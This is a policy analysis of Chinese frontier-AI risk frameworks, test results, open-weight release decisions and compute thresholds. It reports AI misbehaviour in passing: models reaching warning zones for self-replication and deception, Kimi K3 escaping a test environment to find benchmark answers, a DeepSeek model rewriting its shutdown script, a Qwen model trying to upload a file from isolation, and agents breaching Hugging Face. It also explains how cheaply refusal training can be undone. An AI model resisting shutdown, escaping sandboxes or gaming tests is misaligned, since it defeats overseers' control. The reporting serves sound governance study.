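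The framework uses two kinds of boundary. A red line is an outcome that its developers consider intolerable. A yellow line is an early warning, based on a concrete scenario that could lead to such an outcome. Together they divide models into three zones:

| Zone | Required response |
|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
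| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both until the risks are adequately reduced |

The red-zone rule calls for a pause, but it binds only developers who choose to adopt it. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* describes the laboratory and Concordia as requiring tests of extreme-risk capabilities before release. "Requires" is too strong if it suggests that other Chinese companies must comply.

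Self-replication shows how the parts fit together. A model might copy itself onto other computers without human supervision, and the copies would keep running after the original was shut down. To work out how this might happen, the framework's users examine three factors: the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. The environment might be a cloud service where the model works as an agent and has login details for other machines. The threat source might be the model itself, or a person who instructs it to spread.

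The enabling capability is the part that testers can measure. In the Shanghai study, self-replication means that an agent deploys a working copy of itself on another machine or cluster, including its weights, application code and the software environment it needs. Most of the models stayed in the green zone. Certain reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, reached the yellow zone, and none reached the red zone. Under the framework, developers should strengthen safeguards and control deployment for models in the yellow zone, and suspend work on models in the red zone.

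The threshold is the weakest part of this chain, because someone has to judge how close a laboratory score is to the real-world outcome that defines the red line. Suppose a model copies itself in nine out of ten trials, but the testers gave it the passwords. It has shown that it can install a copy, but not that it can break into a protected computer. Two competent teams could put the model in different zones based on this result.

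### Results for 18 models

The Shanghai team tested 18 models from seven developers, finishing on 10 July 2025. None crossed a red line. Eight of the models were Chinese, two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba. Nine came from the American companies Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and one from the French company Mistral. They ranged in size from 7 billion weights to 685 billion, the size of both DeepSeek models.

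| Risk area | What the tests examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers to find hidden text; turning a vulnerability into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Finding errors in laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge; refusal of dangerous requests | Testers could not rule out the yellow zone for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models in the yellow zone |
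| Deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure; deliberate underperformance in tests | Most green, certain reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to follow the set goal while secretly pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Deploying a working copy without supervision | Most green, certain reasoning models yellow |
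| Collusion | Several agents cooperating to commit fraud | No zone assigned |

The team did not assign collusion to a zone because that risk depends on more than a single model's ability. It also noticed that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually declining in newer models.

The framework calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment for models in the yellow zone. If most leading models were already in that zone for persuasion, either the industry was falling well short of the laboratory's standard, or the laboratory had set the yellow line so low that crossing it meant little.

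In biology and chemistry, the testers could neither clear most models nor show that they belonged in the yellow zone, and they called for detailed threat modelling before making stronger claims. What a developer should do in the meantime depends on who has the burden of proof. If developers have to show that a model is safe, an unclear result should lead to the yellow-zone precautions, but if testers have to show that it is dangerous, the developer can carry on as before. The action plan has no rule on this either, and the question will come up often because the worst dangers are also the hardest to test directly.

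The study also could not have restrained any of the 18 models, because Shanghai AI Laboratory had built none of them and their developers had already released them all. The weights of 13 models, including all eight Chinese ones, were public, so "controlled deployment" was no longer possible for them. The study usefully measured risk, but restraint would have required the developers, or a government with authority over them, to run the tests earlier and accept the results.

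### Later versions of the framework

All 18 models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the tests have changed too. In February 2026, version 1.5 of the risk analysis, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), updated five risk areas. For autonomous cyberattacks, it added 17 harder scenarios and a method that sets attackers against defenders so that models can learn to patch vulnerabilities automatically. By then the team was also testing safeguards, and it found that layered defences could make models safer without weakening their core abilities.

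The two organizations later issued version 2.0 of the framework itself. It has specific red lines for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). This companion guide, which Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, keeps the same red and yellow lines and adds society's resilience to the harm in question as a fourth factor in the analysis.

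Tse and colleagues also argue that developers planning to publish weights should set more cautious triggers for the tests before release. If the tests miss a problem, the developer of a closed model can still restrict access or block certain requests once it discovers the problem. A developer that has published its weights no longer has those options, so it needs a wider margin of safety beforehand.

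Concordia AI also runs its own monitoring platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, after an update to the platform, its risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The mostly green results of July 2025 are therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Concordia AI can publicly report that a model has crossed a threshold, but it cannot make the developer respond.

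### China's checks before release

Chinese regulators can hold back an AI product, because a company must complete a safety assessment and file with the authorities before it opens a generative AI service to the public. CAICT describes filing, safety assessment and special enforcement campaigns as the core of China's system, which applies at specific stages of development and deployment.

This is a restraint provision by the definition used here, because it makes a release conditional on a check. But it applies when a service opens, not when training starts, and officials mostly check content and data.

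A content test examines what a model produces for an ordinary user, such as illegal or discriminatory answers, while an ability test examines what the model could do if someone tried hard to make it. A model that refuses every question about dangerous viruses would do well on a content test but might still contain the knowledge needed to grow them. Anyone who removed the refusals, which is much easier with open weights, would then have access to that knowledge. The Shanghai study dealt with this by measuring both hazardous knowledge and refusals in the same area.

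The published Chinese tests and standards focus mostly on content. An AI safety benchmark from China's AI Industry Alliance covers content safety, data security and ethics, according to CAICT, which says it helps companies stay within compliance limits. Its three areas do not include dangerous abilities such as designing a weapon or evading human control. A national standard on generative AI sets out detailed practices for training data, such as excluding personal information and copyrighted works unless the developer has explicit permission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of the standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In its introduction, CSET questioned whether regulators could enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid turnover of models in China.

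Testing for dangerous abilities has developed mostly outside this compulsory system. AI Frontiers described the Shanghai study as a significant step because Chinese testers had paid limited attention to risks such as strategic deception and the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, was not yet set up to run evaluations in 2025. It had no dedicated staff or budget, although members such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT did test models.

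The 2026 version of TC260's framework comes with a fuller account of who should test. Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, described three layers of testing in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026): companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and carry out spot checks. Testers should also adjust the content and scenarios of their tests as the technology changes, and run both staged assessments and emergency tests throughout a system's life.

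The outside layers matter because a company that assesses only itself has an obvious reason to pass. TC260 makes a related complaint about closed models: the developer alone designs their safety mechanisms, under rules that outsiders struggle to audit. The three layers specify who tests much better than the action plan does, but the framework is still weak on what follows a failed test. It is guidance, so regulators would need some other rule to punish a company or block its product.

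The tests also have gaps. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission's office, told the same outlet that China urgently needs routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. These tests would mostly check whether a model is sound and well protected, and would not show how much damage a sound model could do.

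Under the domestic system, Chinese officials already make release depend on a test of content, so the plan's lack of any such condition can't be due to unfamiliarity with the idea. It is much less clear that they have a test of dangerous capabilities that they would trust enough to use in the same way.

### Tracing AI services

Traceability could mean tracing a fake video to the service that generated it, or an AI agent's actions to the person who gave it instructions. Either would help investigators, and might also deter some people who expect to be caught.

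China already relies on labels for the first of these tasks. Companies must add explicit labels, which viewers can see, and implicit ones, which software can read. CAICT found that many AI-generated clips on short-video platforms still had no label, partly because detecting hidden labels is unreliable and expensive. Different kinds of watermark and text label are also hard to combine.

Tracing becomes even harder when content moves between platforms. A service may record an image's origin in the file's metadata, but another platform can destroy that record when it compresses or re-encodes the file. Some platforms may also choose not to read or keep a competitor's metadata, for commercial, technical or privacy reasons. An international tracing system would need companies in many countries to preserve the same information, and the action plan does not specify what that information would be.

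A careful criminal can avoid much of this by running an open-weight model on a private computer. Tse and colleagues point out that such a user can generate content without any label and remove labelling mechanisms built into the weights. The plan refers to AI "services", a term that fits hosted products better than downloaded models. Traceability would therefore probably work best against ordinary misuse through a company's website. It would do much less against the most capable attackers, and it would stop a release only if officials acted on what they had traced.

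### Sharing test results between countries

Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's safety assessment instead of repeating it. Governments already do this with many ordinary products, which spares exporters from having the same goods tested in every market. Point 12 presents it as part of capacity building, alongside joint laboratories and training for developing countries. Recognition makes sense for a government that cannot afford to test frontier models itself. But if only a few countries can run the tests, most governments would be accepting results from China, the United States or Britain without having any of their own for others to accept.

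Two countries would first have to agree on what they had tested. The name of a model is not enough, because its behaviour can change with an update, a different set of safeguards or access to new tools. They would also need to share the test method in detail. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. A laboratory that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 10%. If another laboratory allows 20 independent attempts and counts any success, the expected rate is:

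1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88%

Both figures are correct and describe the same model. They differ because the test methods differed. A government that received only the headline number could easily think the difference reflected how dangerous the model was.

Even if the countries used identical methods and accepted the figure of 88%, they might set different limits on what is tolerable. They could therefore recognize each other's measurements much more easily than each other's verdicts. Company practice gives an idea of how far apart the verdicts could be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes differences between developers in their thresholds, how often they test, and the buffer they leave between a test result and the threshold. Some developers provide for deleting a model's weights in serious cases, while others provide only for pausing development.

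Trust would be another obstacle, because a country has to believe that the foreign tester was independent and that the developer did not prepare the model for the test. Publishing the questions would help with the first concern but worsen the second, because developers could train on them. Questions in tests on biological weapons may also contain hazardous information.

Chinese and Western safety testing already have some common ground. Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, open-source evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, in its 2025 study. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw the laboratory's work as converging with American and British evaluations in both the risks and the methods, according to AI Frontiers. In the United States, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access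 to certain frontier models before release, GCSP reports. The order rejects compulsory licensing and concentrates on cybersecurity, so Chinese and American results might be comparable in cyber offence sooner than in biology or loss of control.

Using the same software does not give testers a common standard, however, and those in China have not yet agreed on one. CAICT found no industry consensus on test methods, data sets or metrics, which makes it hard to compare results from different institutions. Recognizing foreign assessments would be premature if two laboratories in the same country could not readily compare their results.

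The international picture in late 2026 is similar. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report by Chinese and foreign experts, examined 24 countries using public information up to 31 August. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks, limiting what systems may do and controlling deployment.

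The experts also went further than the action plan on what testing should involve. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, they recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and the option of shutting a system down. But they listed comparable and reviewable safety evaluations among the things countries still needed to develop together. Sixteen months after the plan called for mutual recognition platforms, governments therefore still lacked much of the shared evidence those platforms would need.

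## Open source: sharing models and the limits on sharing

A safety test is much less useful after a developer has published a model's weights, because people who already have copies can ignore the result. The action plan nevertheless favours sharing. Point 5 calls for an open ecosystem in which countries pool software, documents and other resources. Its phrase "non-sensitive technology resources" is the plan's only hint of a limit on sharing.

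### What Point 5 asks countries to share

Developers publish open-source software under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. Point 5 applies this idea to AI. In the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the point's first sentence is about dialogue on governance, and the other three are about open source.

They begin with "cross-border open-source communities", groups of developers in different countries who work on the same projects. These developers need somewhere to store and exchange files, which explains the call for "secure, reliable" platforms. "Secure" presumably refers to break-ins and tampered files. This was a reasonable concern, since a year later escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a major platform of this kind. "Reliable" may also mean that no foreign government can cut off access. Hugging Face is an American company, and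 version 3.0 of TC260's framework lists export controls as a threat to supplies of software, tools and services as well as chips.

The next clauses are about cost. Countries should share "basic resources", lower the thresholds for innovation and application, and avoid redundant investment. Training a large model is expensive and copying one costs almost nothing, so ten countries that each train a similar model waste most of the money. But lower thresholds also help people with bad intentions. TC260 warns that AI already lets attackers carry out complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in ordinary language.

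An "open-source compliance system" would normally help developers follow licences, for example by crediting the original authors. The plan also calls on all parties to "clarify and implement" technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. This wording is firm by the plan's standards, but the plan does not identify the guidelines. They could require platforms to scan uploaded files for malicious code, which would protect the people who download them, or to refuse any model that had failed a test for dangerous abilities, which would be a restraint provision. The guide by Concordia AI and Z.AI, which has more cautious triggers for testing open-weight models, could serve as a starting point, but it came later and is voluntary.

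The only development resources Point 5 names are technical documentation and documentation for application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. It does not mention models or weights. Companies with closed models also publish API documentation, because their customers need it. "Basic resources" could include weights, but a government could follow Point 5 fairly faithfully without any company in its territory publishing a model. Yao et al. nonetheless count supplying open-source models among the things China is doing to carry out the plan.

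### "Non-sensitive technology resources"

The last clause of Point 5 calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources". This implies that the drafters consider some resources sensitive and do not want those to flow as freely. The plan does not define "non-sensitive" or specify who should apply the term.

Later Chinese documents use "sensitive" in at least two ways. In version 2.0 of its framework, TC260 used it for training data that developers should exclude, in fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). In version 3.0, TC260 uses it for information that a model has absorbed from its training data and might leak. TC260 describes this information as hidden in the model's parameters, or weights.

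Very different models would count as sensitive under these meanings. A small model trained on hospital records could contain patients' private details without being able to help anyone build a weapon. A frontier model trained only on public scientific papers might help someone make a pathogen even if it contained no secrets. "Sensitive" might also have a strategic meaning and cover chip designs or training methods that a government wants to keep from its rivals.

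Because the plan lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles, each government would probably decide for itself what was sensitive. That could be awkward for Beijing, because Washington could call advanced chip technology sensitive and claim that its export controls were consistent with Point 5, even though Point 2 calls for fewer technology barriers and TC260 describes such controls as malicious. If companies decided instead, each would be judging its own product.

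Even with a definition of "sensitive" and someone to apply it, the clause would not forbid anything. Its call for countries to let resources flow covers only non-sensitive ones, so a company that published a model everyone agreed was sensitive would not be acting against Point 5.

### Why open weights limit later restraint

A developer that has published a model's weights can still filter or shut down its own service, but it cannot control other people's copies.

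Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a recent example. The company launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers. The testers found that K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks but set a new high for open-weight models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws.

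Moonshot published the weights as promised. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), K3 escaped from a British test environment to try to find a benchmark's answers online. When the escape drew scrutiny in August, other people already had copies of the model that Moonshot could not change.

Ordinary open-source software also leaves old copies in circulation, but the problem is less serious there. Users have good reason to install a security fix because it protects them. A better safeguard on an AI model often protects other people from the user, so the users who most worry regulators have no reason to install it. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that others may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that a developer cannot update or repair all the copies.

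Removing a safeguard can be cheap. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting its weights with further training, and anyone who has the weights can adjust them back by training on examples in which the model complies. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose someone retrains it on 10 million tokens of such examples:

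6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is a millionth of the original training compute.

Other safeguards run on the provider's servers, so they don't come with downloaded weights. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), Concordia AI reported in late November 2026 that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. A downloaded copy would presumably behave more like the unguarded version unless its user added filters.

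A pause condition could therefore stop a developer from training a successor, but it would not switch off the copies already in use. A capability cap would have to take effect before publication, when testers may not yet know what users can do with the model once they have better tools. Compute limits would also be harder to apply, because a laboratory that starts from someone else's published weights can skip the part of training that uses the most compute.

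Size slows the spread of the largest models. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so even at one byte per weight it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, though users can rent suitable machines. Moonshot also attached a restrictive licence to the weights, according to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A licence probably won't deter criminals, though it may deter companies that fear a lawsuit.

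### The case for open weights

Yao et al. argue for openness mainly because it widens access. They say developing countries face high costs, inadequate infrastructure and weak support for local languages. Open weights especially help with language, because local developers can train a published model further on their own language without asking the company that made it. In Malaysia, the company Skyvast Cloud runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. Malaysia's national AI platform and a national laboratory have adapted Z.ai's models locally so that the country keeps control of its data.

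These users benefit because nobody can recall the weights. A foreign supplier can withdraw a hosted service from a hospital, or a foreign government can order it to, but neither can take away a model that the hospital runs on its own machines. The hospital probably could not have this assurance if the developer could switch off every copy. Running free weights still requires expensive hardware, though, so the poorest countries may gain little from them without more computing power.

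Open weights also make outside scrutiny easier. Researchers who use a hosted service see only its answers, and the company can change the model between tests or close their accounts. With the weights, they can keep one version, repeat each other's experiments and study what happens inside the network. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said that one of Alibaba's open models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). Cohere sells competing models, so its claim calls for some caution, but other researchers can download the same model and check. They cannot check everything, because developers often publish weights without the training data.

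Supporters also argue that open weights keep a few companies from deciding who may use advanced AI and at what price. Webster notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic now face cheaper competition from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, whose models customers can run and modify themselves. This argument is stronger for using AI than for developing it. Yao et al. find that a few countries and companies also dominate computing power and data, and publishing a model does not give others what they need to train the next one.

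How much these benefits should count depends on the model. Almost everything favours publishing a model that can translate school textbooks but cannot do much harm. The case is much weaker for a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, because a single misuse might outweigh all the benefits. Experts had begun to move away from all-or-nothing positions by 2024, when *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, by Bateman, Baer and colleagues, described the conflict between "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps as receding. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing weights in tiers, with each decision based on demonstrated safety and the risks of the context.

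China, like other governments, is promoting openness before settling these questions. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* finds that governments "from Brussels to Beijing" encourage more open AI while leaving the significant risks largely unaddressed.

### Chinese warnings and qualifications since the plan

TC260 addressed the risks of open weights within two months of the plan, in version 2.0 of its framework. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative discussion of those risks. The committee warned that a defect in a published model could spread to the products others build on it. Point 5 of the action plan calls for closer links between "upstream and downstream products", and a defect would spread through those links.

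TC260 also warned in version 2.0 that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". To counter open-source risks, it proposed stronger assessments of how flaws spread from one model to another, a response Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. Such assessments could help an honest company that has built its product on a faulty model, but they would do little to stop criminals from making a model malicious on purpose.

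Version 3.0 prohibits certain ways of downloading and using open-source models, according to CCTV News. Asked how this fits with innovation, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng argued for a "dynamic balance", in which safety measures become stricter as the risk rises. But the prohibitions restrict users, so developers remain free to publish models. Even if the guidance became law, Chinese regulators would struggle to enforce it against someone who downloads a Chinese model abroad.

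China's leaders have endorsed both openness and control. In his July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference, Xi called for encouraging open source and, under a separate heading, ensuring security and controllability. Webster warns against treating the line on open source as a decision to back open weights whatever the risk. He points out that a key Chinese regulation on generative AI gives development and security equal emphasis, and concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them. Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) reports that some policy analysts thought tighter rules might be imminent because models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were quickly catching up with the frontier.

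Two international statements from that month qualify their support for open source in different ways. They are the 2026 Chair's Statement, which Jiemian reproduces, and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) group's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), from a forum that China hosted in Chengdu on 24 July. APEC includes both China and the United States.

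| Text | What it supports | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Action plan, Point 5 (July 2025) | Open flow of technology resources | "Non-sensitive" resources only |
| 2026 Chair's Statement, point 3 | Joint development of open-source ecosystems | "In a responsible manner", with respect for companies' choices and intellectual property |
| APEC statement (July 2026) | Open-source models and projects | Those with "strong security assurance" |

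The Chair's Statement drops the word "non-sensitive", the compliance system and the safety guidelines, and substitutes the vague phrase "in a responsible manner". That phrase describes how "we" should encourage open source, so it does not define what would make a company's release irresponsible. Point 8 calls for guardrails from leading companies but does not distinguish between open and closed models.

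Point 3 also calls for respect for "the independent choices of enterprises". That wording protects a company that keeps its weights private as much as one that publishes them. A compulsory test before publication would fit poorly with this principle, because such a test is meant to override some companies' choices.

The condition in the APEC statement is more useful because it applies to the models themselves. A government could follow it by refusing to fund or buy open models that lacked strong security assurance during development and deployment. But "security assurance" may mean only protection against hackers and faulty code, and the statement includes no call for governments to block a model that does not meet the condition.

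### Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen4-Max and DeepSeek's new policy

Two Chinese companies had to decide in autumn 2026 whether to publish the weights of new flagship models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, promised the weights by 4 November, and then published them. Before the release, it removed cyberattack-related material from the model's training. Constantin reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own hacking test, which is based on real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material.

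The cut removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, K3. K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks. The uncut version improved on that by 57.2 percentage points, and the version Moonshot released improved on it by 47.7. Removing training material is probably harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because it leaves less hidden ability for a user to unlock. But a user with suitable data could still try to restore the ability.

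Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. By its count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so K3.1 Pro stayed below a level that was already available to everyone. This standard is weak because it depends on what rivals have published. If K3 had been the best open model at the time, the same reasoning would have led Moonshot to stop at about 33%. One incautious release can therefore raise the level that every other developer considers acceptable, whereas a capability cap would fix that level in advance.

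There is no evidence that the action plan influenced Moonshot. More likely causes are the criticism of K3 over the summer and the growing fears of AI-powered hacking that AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes. If official guidance did play a part, the 2026 Chair's Statement and version 3.0 of TC260's framework are more likely influences than the plan, because they were more recent and more specific about cyberattacks.

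Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November as a paid service and in its own apps, without publishing the weights. Alibaba too had removed training data meant to improve attack skills, but kept data for defensive tasks such as finding and fixing software flaws. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to Stan.

It is unclear why Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max's weights. Safety may have been a reason, but a commercial motive is at least as plausible, because other cloud companies could use the weights to sell access to the same model. The safety explanation is also weaker because Kimi K3.1, whose weights were already public, scored 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Qwen4-Max scored 48.5. A capable hacker would therefore lose little by not having Qwen4-Max's weights, although the model could still be more dangerous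 in another field, such as biology.

The decision returned Alibaba to its earlier practice after one Max model with open weights. Qwen3.8-Max, from August 2026, was the first in the series to have them, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum. Alibaba also promised open weights for smaller Qwen4 models. As with Moonshot, there is no evidence that the action plan influenced the decision. Alibaba can still restrict or shut down Qwen4-Max, whereas Moonshot has given up that option for K3.1 Pro.

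On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy, which requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek will compare each candidate model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed models. The policy also restricts opening the weights of DeepSeek's most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

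DeepSeek's policy is a voluntary restraint provision, and it comes much closer than Point 5 to defining what is too sensitive to share. In it, DeepSeek refers to the red-line categories in the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, so here there is at least a documented link between a Chinese safety framework and a company's release rules. The comparison with the strongest downloadable model could have the same weakness as Moonshot's standard, since the threshold would rise whenever a rival published a more capable model. DeepSeek can also change the policy at any time.

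## Computing power: a call to build more, with no ceiling

Training an AI model takes chips, electricity and data centres, and the action plan calls on countries to build more of all three. Any limit on computing power would probably appear in the plan's clauses on computing, but every one of those clauses either adds computing power or makes it easier or cheaper to use.

### Points 2, 4 and 7

Point 4 is the plan's most direct call to build more computing power. The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for faster construction of clean power, networks, data centres and "intelligent computing power", the usual Chinese term for chips specialized for AI. It also calls for a "unified computing power standard system" and support for developing countries.

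| Clause | Likely effect if countries carried it out |
|---|---|
| Faster construction of power, data centres and computing power (Point 4) | More chips, and more electricity to run them |
| "Unified computing power standard system" (Point 4) | Easier pooling of capacity between owners |
| Fewer "technology barriers" (Point 2) | Easier access to foreign chips and know-how |
| Energy and water efficiency standards (Point 7) | Less electricity and water per calculation |
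| Low-power chips and efficient algorithms (Point 7) | More training from the same power supply |
| Joint work on AI infrastructure (Point 12) | More capacity in developing countries |

A company could comply with everything in the table and still train a model of any size.

Point 7 concerns scarce resources, but its efficiency standard would not cap total use. If a data centre with a fixed power supply halves the energy it needs per operation, it can do twice as much training. China's 2011 water directive capped the country's total water use, whereas Point 7 would only reduce the water used per unit of computing. The plan also has no way to check whether even this modest aim is met, and Wu calls its environmental pledges "largely aspirational" without transparent carbon accounting or independent verification.

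The case for building more is strongest in countries that have very little computing power. A government with no large data centre has more reason to ask for one than to worry about a ceiling on training runs. Yao et al. expect the growing concentration of computing resources to widen a "computing divide". By their count, the United States has invested more than $90 billion in computing clusters and the energy to run them since OpenAI and its partners set up the Stargate project.

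Beijing has kept to this approach. The AI cooperation plan that Chinese ministries issued in July 2026 includes better access to computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government. The summary in the Hunan government's *China Issues Action Plan on AI Cooperation, Development* (2026) refers to "more inclusive intelligent computing services".

### Counting the compute in a training run

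A compute limit needs a way to count. For many current models, the rule of thumb given earlier needs one refinement, which is to count only the active weights, or parameters:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, and calculating how the weight should change takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations. Only active weights are counted because many large models consist of separate groups of weights, called experts, and use only a few groups for any given token. The idle weights take up memory but add almost no arithmetic.

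DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A hypothetical larger model with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need:

6 × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, close to 700 billion, would put its training at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 18 times too high. If a treaty used only the word "parameters", the same model could therefore fall on either side of a limit, depending on which ones were counted.

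An official example from European regulators fits the same rule of thumb. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the guidelines put the compute for training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

### The European line at 10²⁵

The European Union's AI Act contains a compute threshold, although it is not a ceiling. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the category of models with systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of that amount, while training the hypothetical model would take 80% more than the threshold.

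The developer of the larger model could still train and sell it. The developer would have to notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), and take steps to make the model safe and secure, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The power to restrict access is a real restraint, but the Commission has to decide to use it on a particular model, because crossing 10²⁵ does not block a model automatically.

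The threshold has not changed, despite pressure to revise it. France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. The European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act in July through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the consolidated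 text of 27 July keeps the threshold at 10²⁵.

An outdated threshold would do more damage as a ceiling than as a trigger for regulation. When ordinary models pass the European threshold, more companies have to file paperwork and assess risks, perhaps unnecessarily. If the threshold were a ceiling, those companies would have to stop. Governments would then be under heavy pressure to raise it, and each increase would let developers train larger models. Even if the ceiling stayed the same, better algorithms can produce a more dangerous model with the same compute. Article 51 partly addresses these problems by requiring the Commission to adjust the threshold for algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware when necessary.

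### How an outsider would check a limit

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) offer two ways to estimate training compute. One uses the model's architecture, as in the formula above. The other uses the number of chips, how long they ran and at what speed. Providers have to keep records of their method, but both methods depend on figures that the developer holds.

The hardware method is more useful to an inspector because chips and buildings are harder to fake than a token count. PPC Land reports another official example, in which a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, roughly half its theoretical peak. At that speed, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.7 million chip-hours, which is 24 days on a cluster of 10,000 chips or about eight months on 1,000.

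Inspectors enforcing a limit near 10²⁵ would look for thousands of chips working on one job for weeks. They would also have to show that the chips were training a model, because the same cluster could be answering customers' questions. That also uses a lot of electricity, so a power bill would not be proof of training. Inspectors would probably need the data centre's job records and some assurance that the operator had not edited them. They would also need to know about other sites, since a developer could split one run between several data centres or pause it and continue elsewhere. The European rule covers split runs on paper by counting "cumulative" computation.

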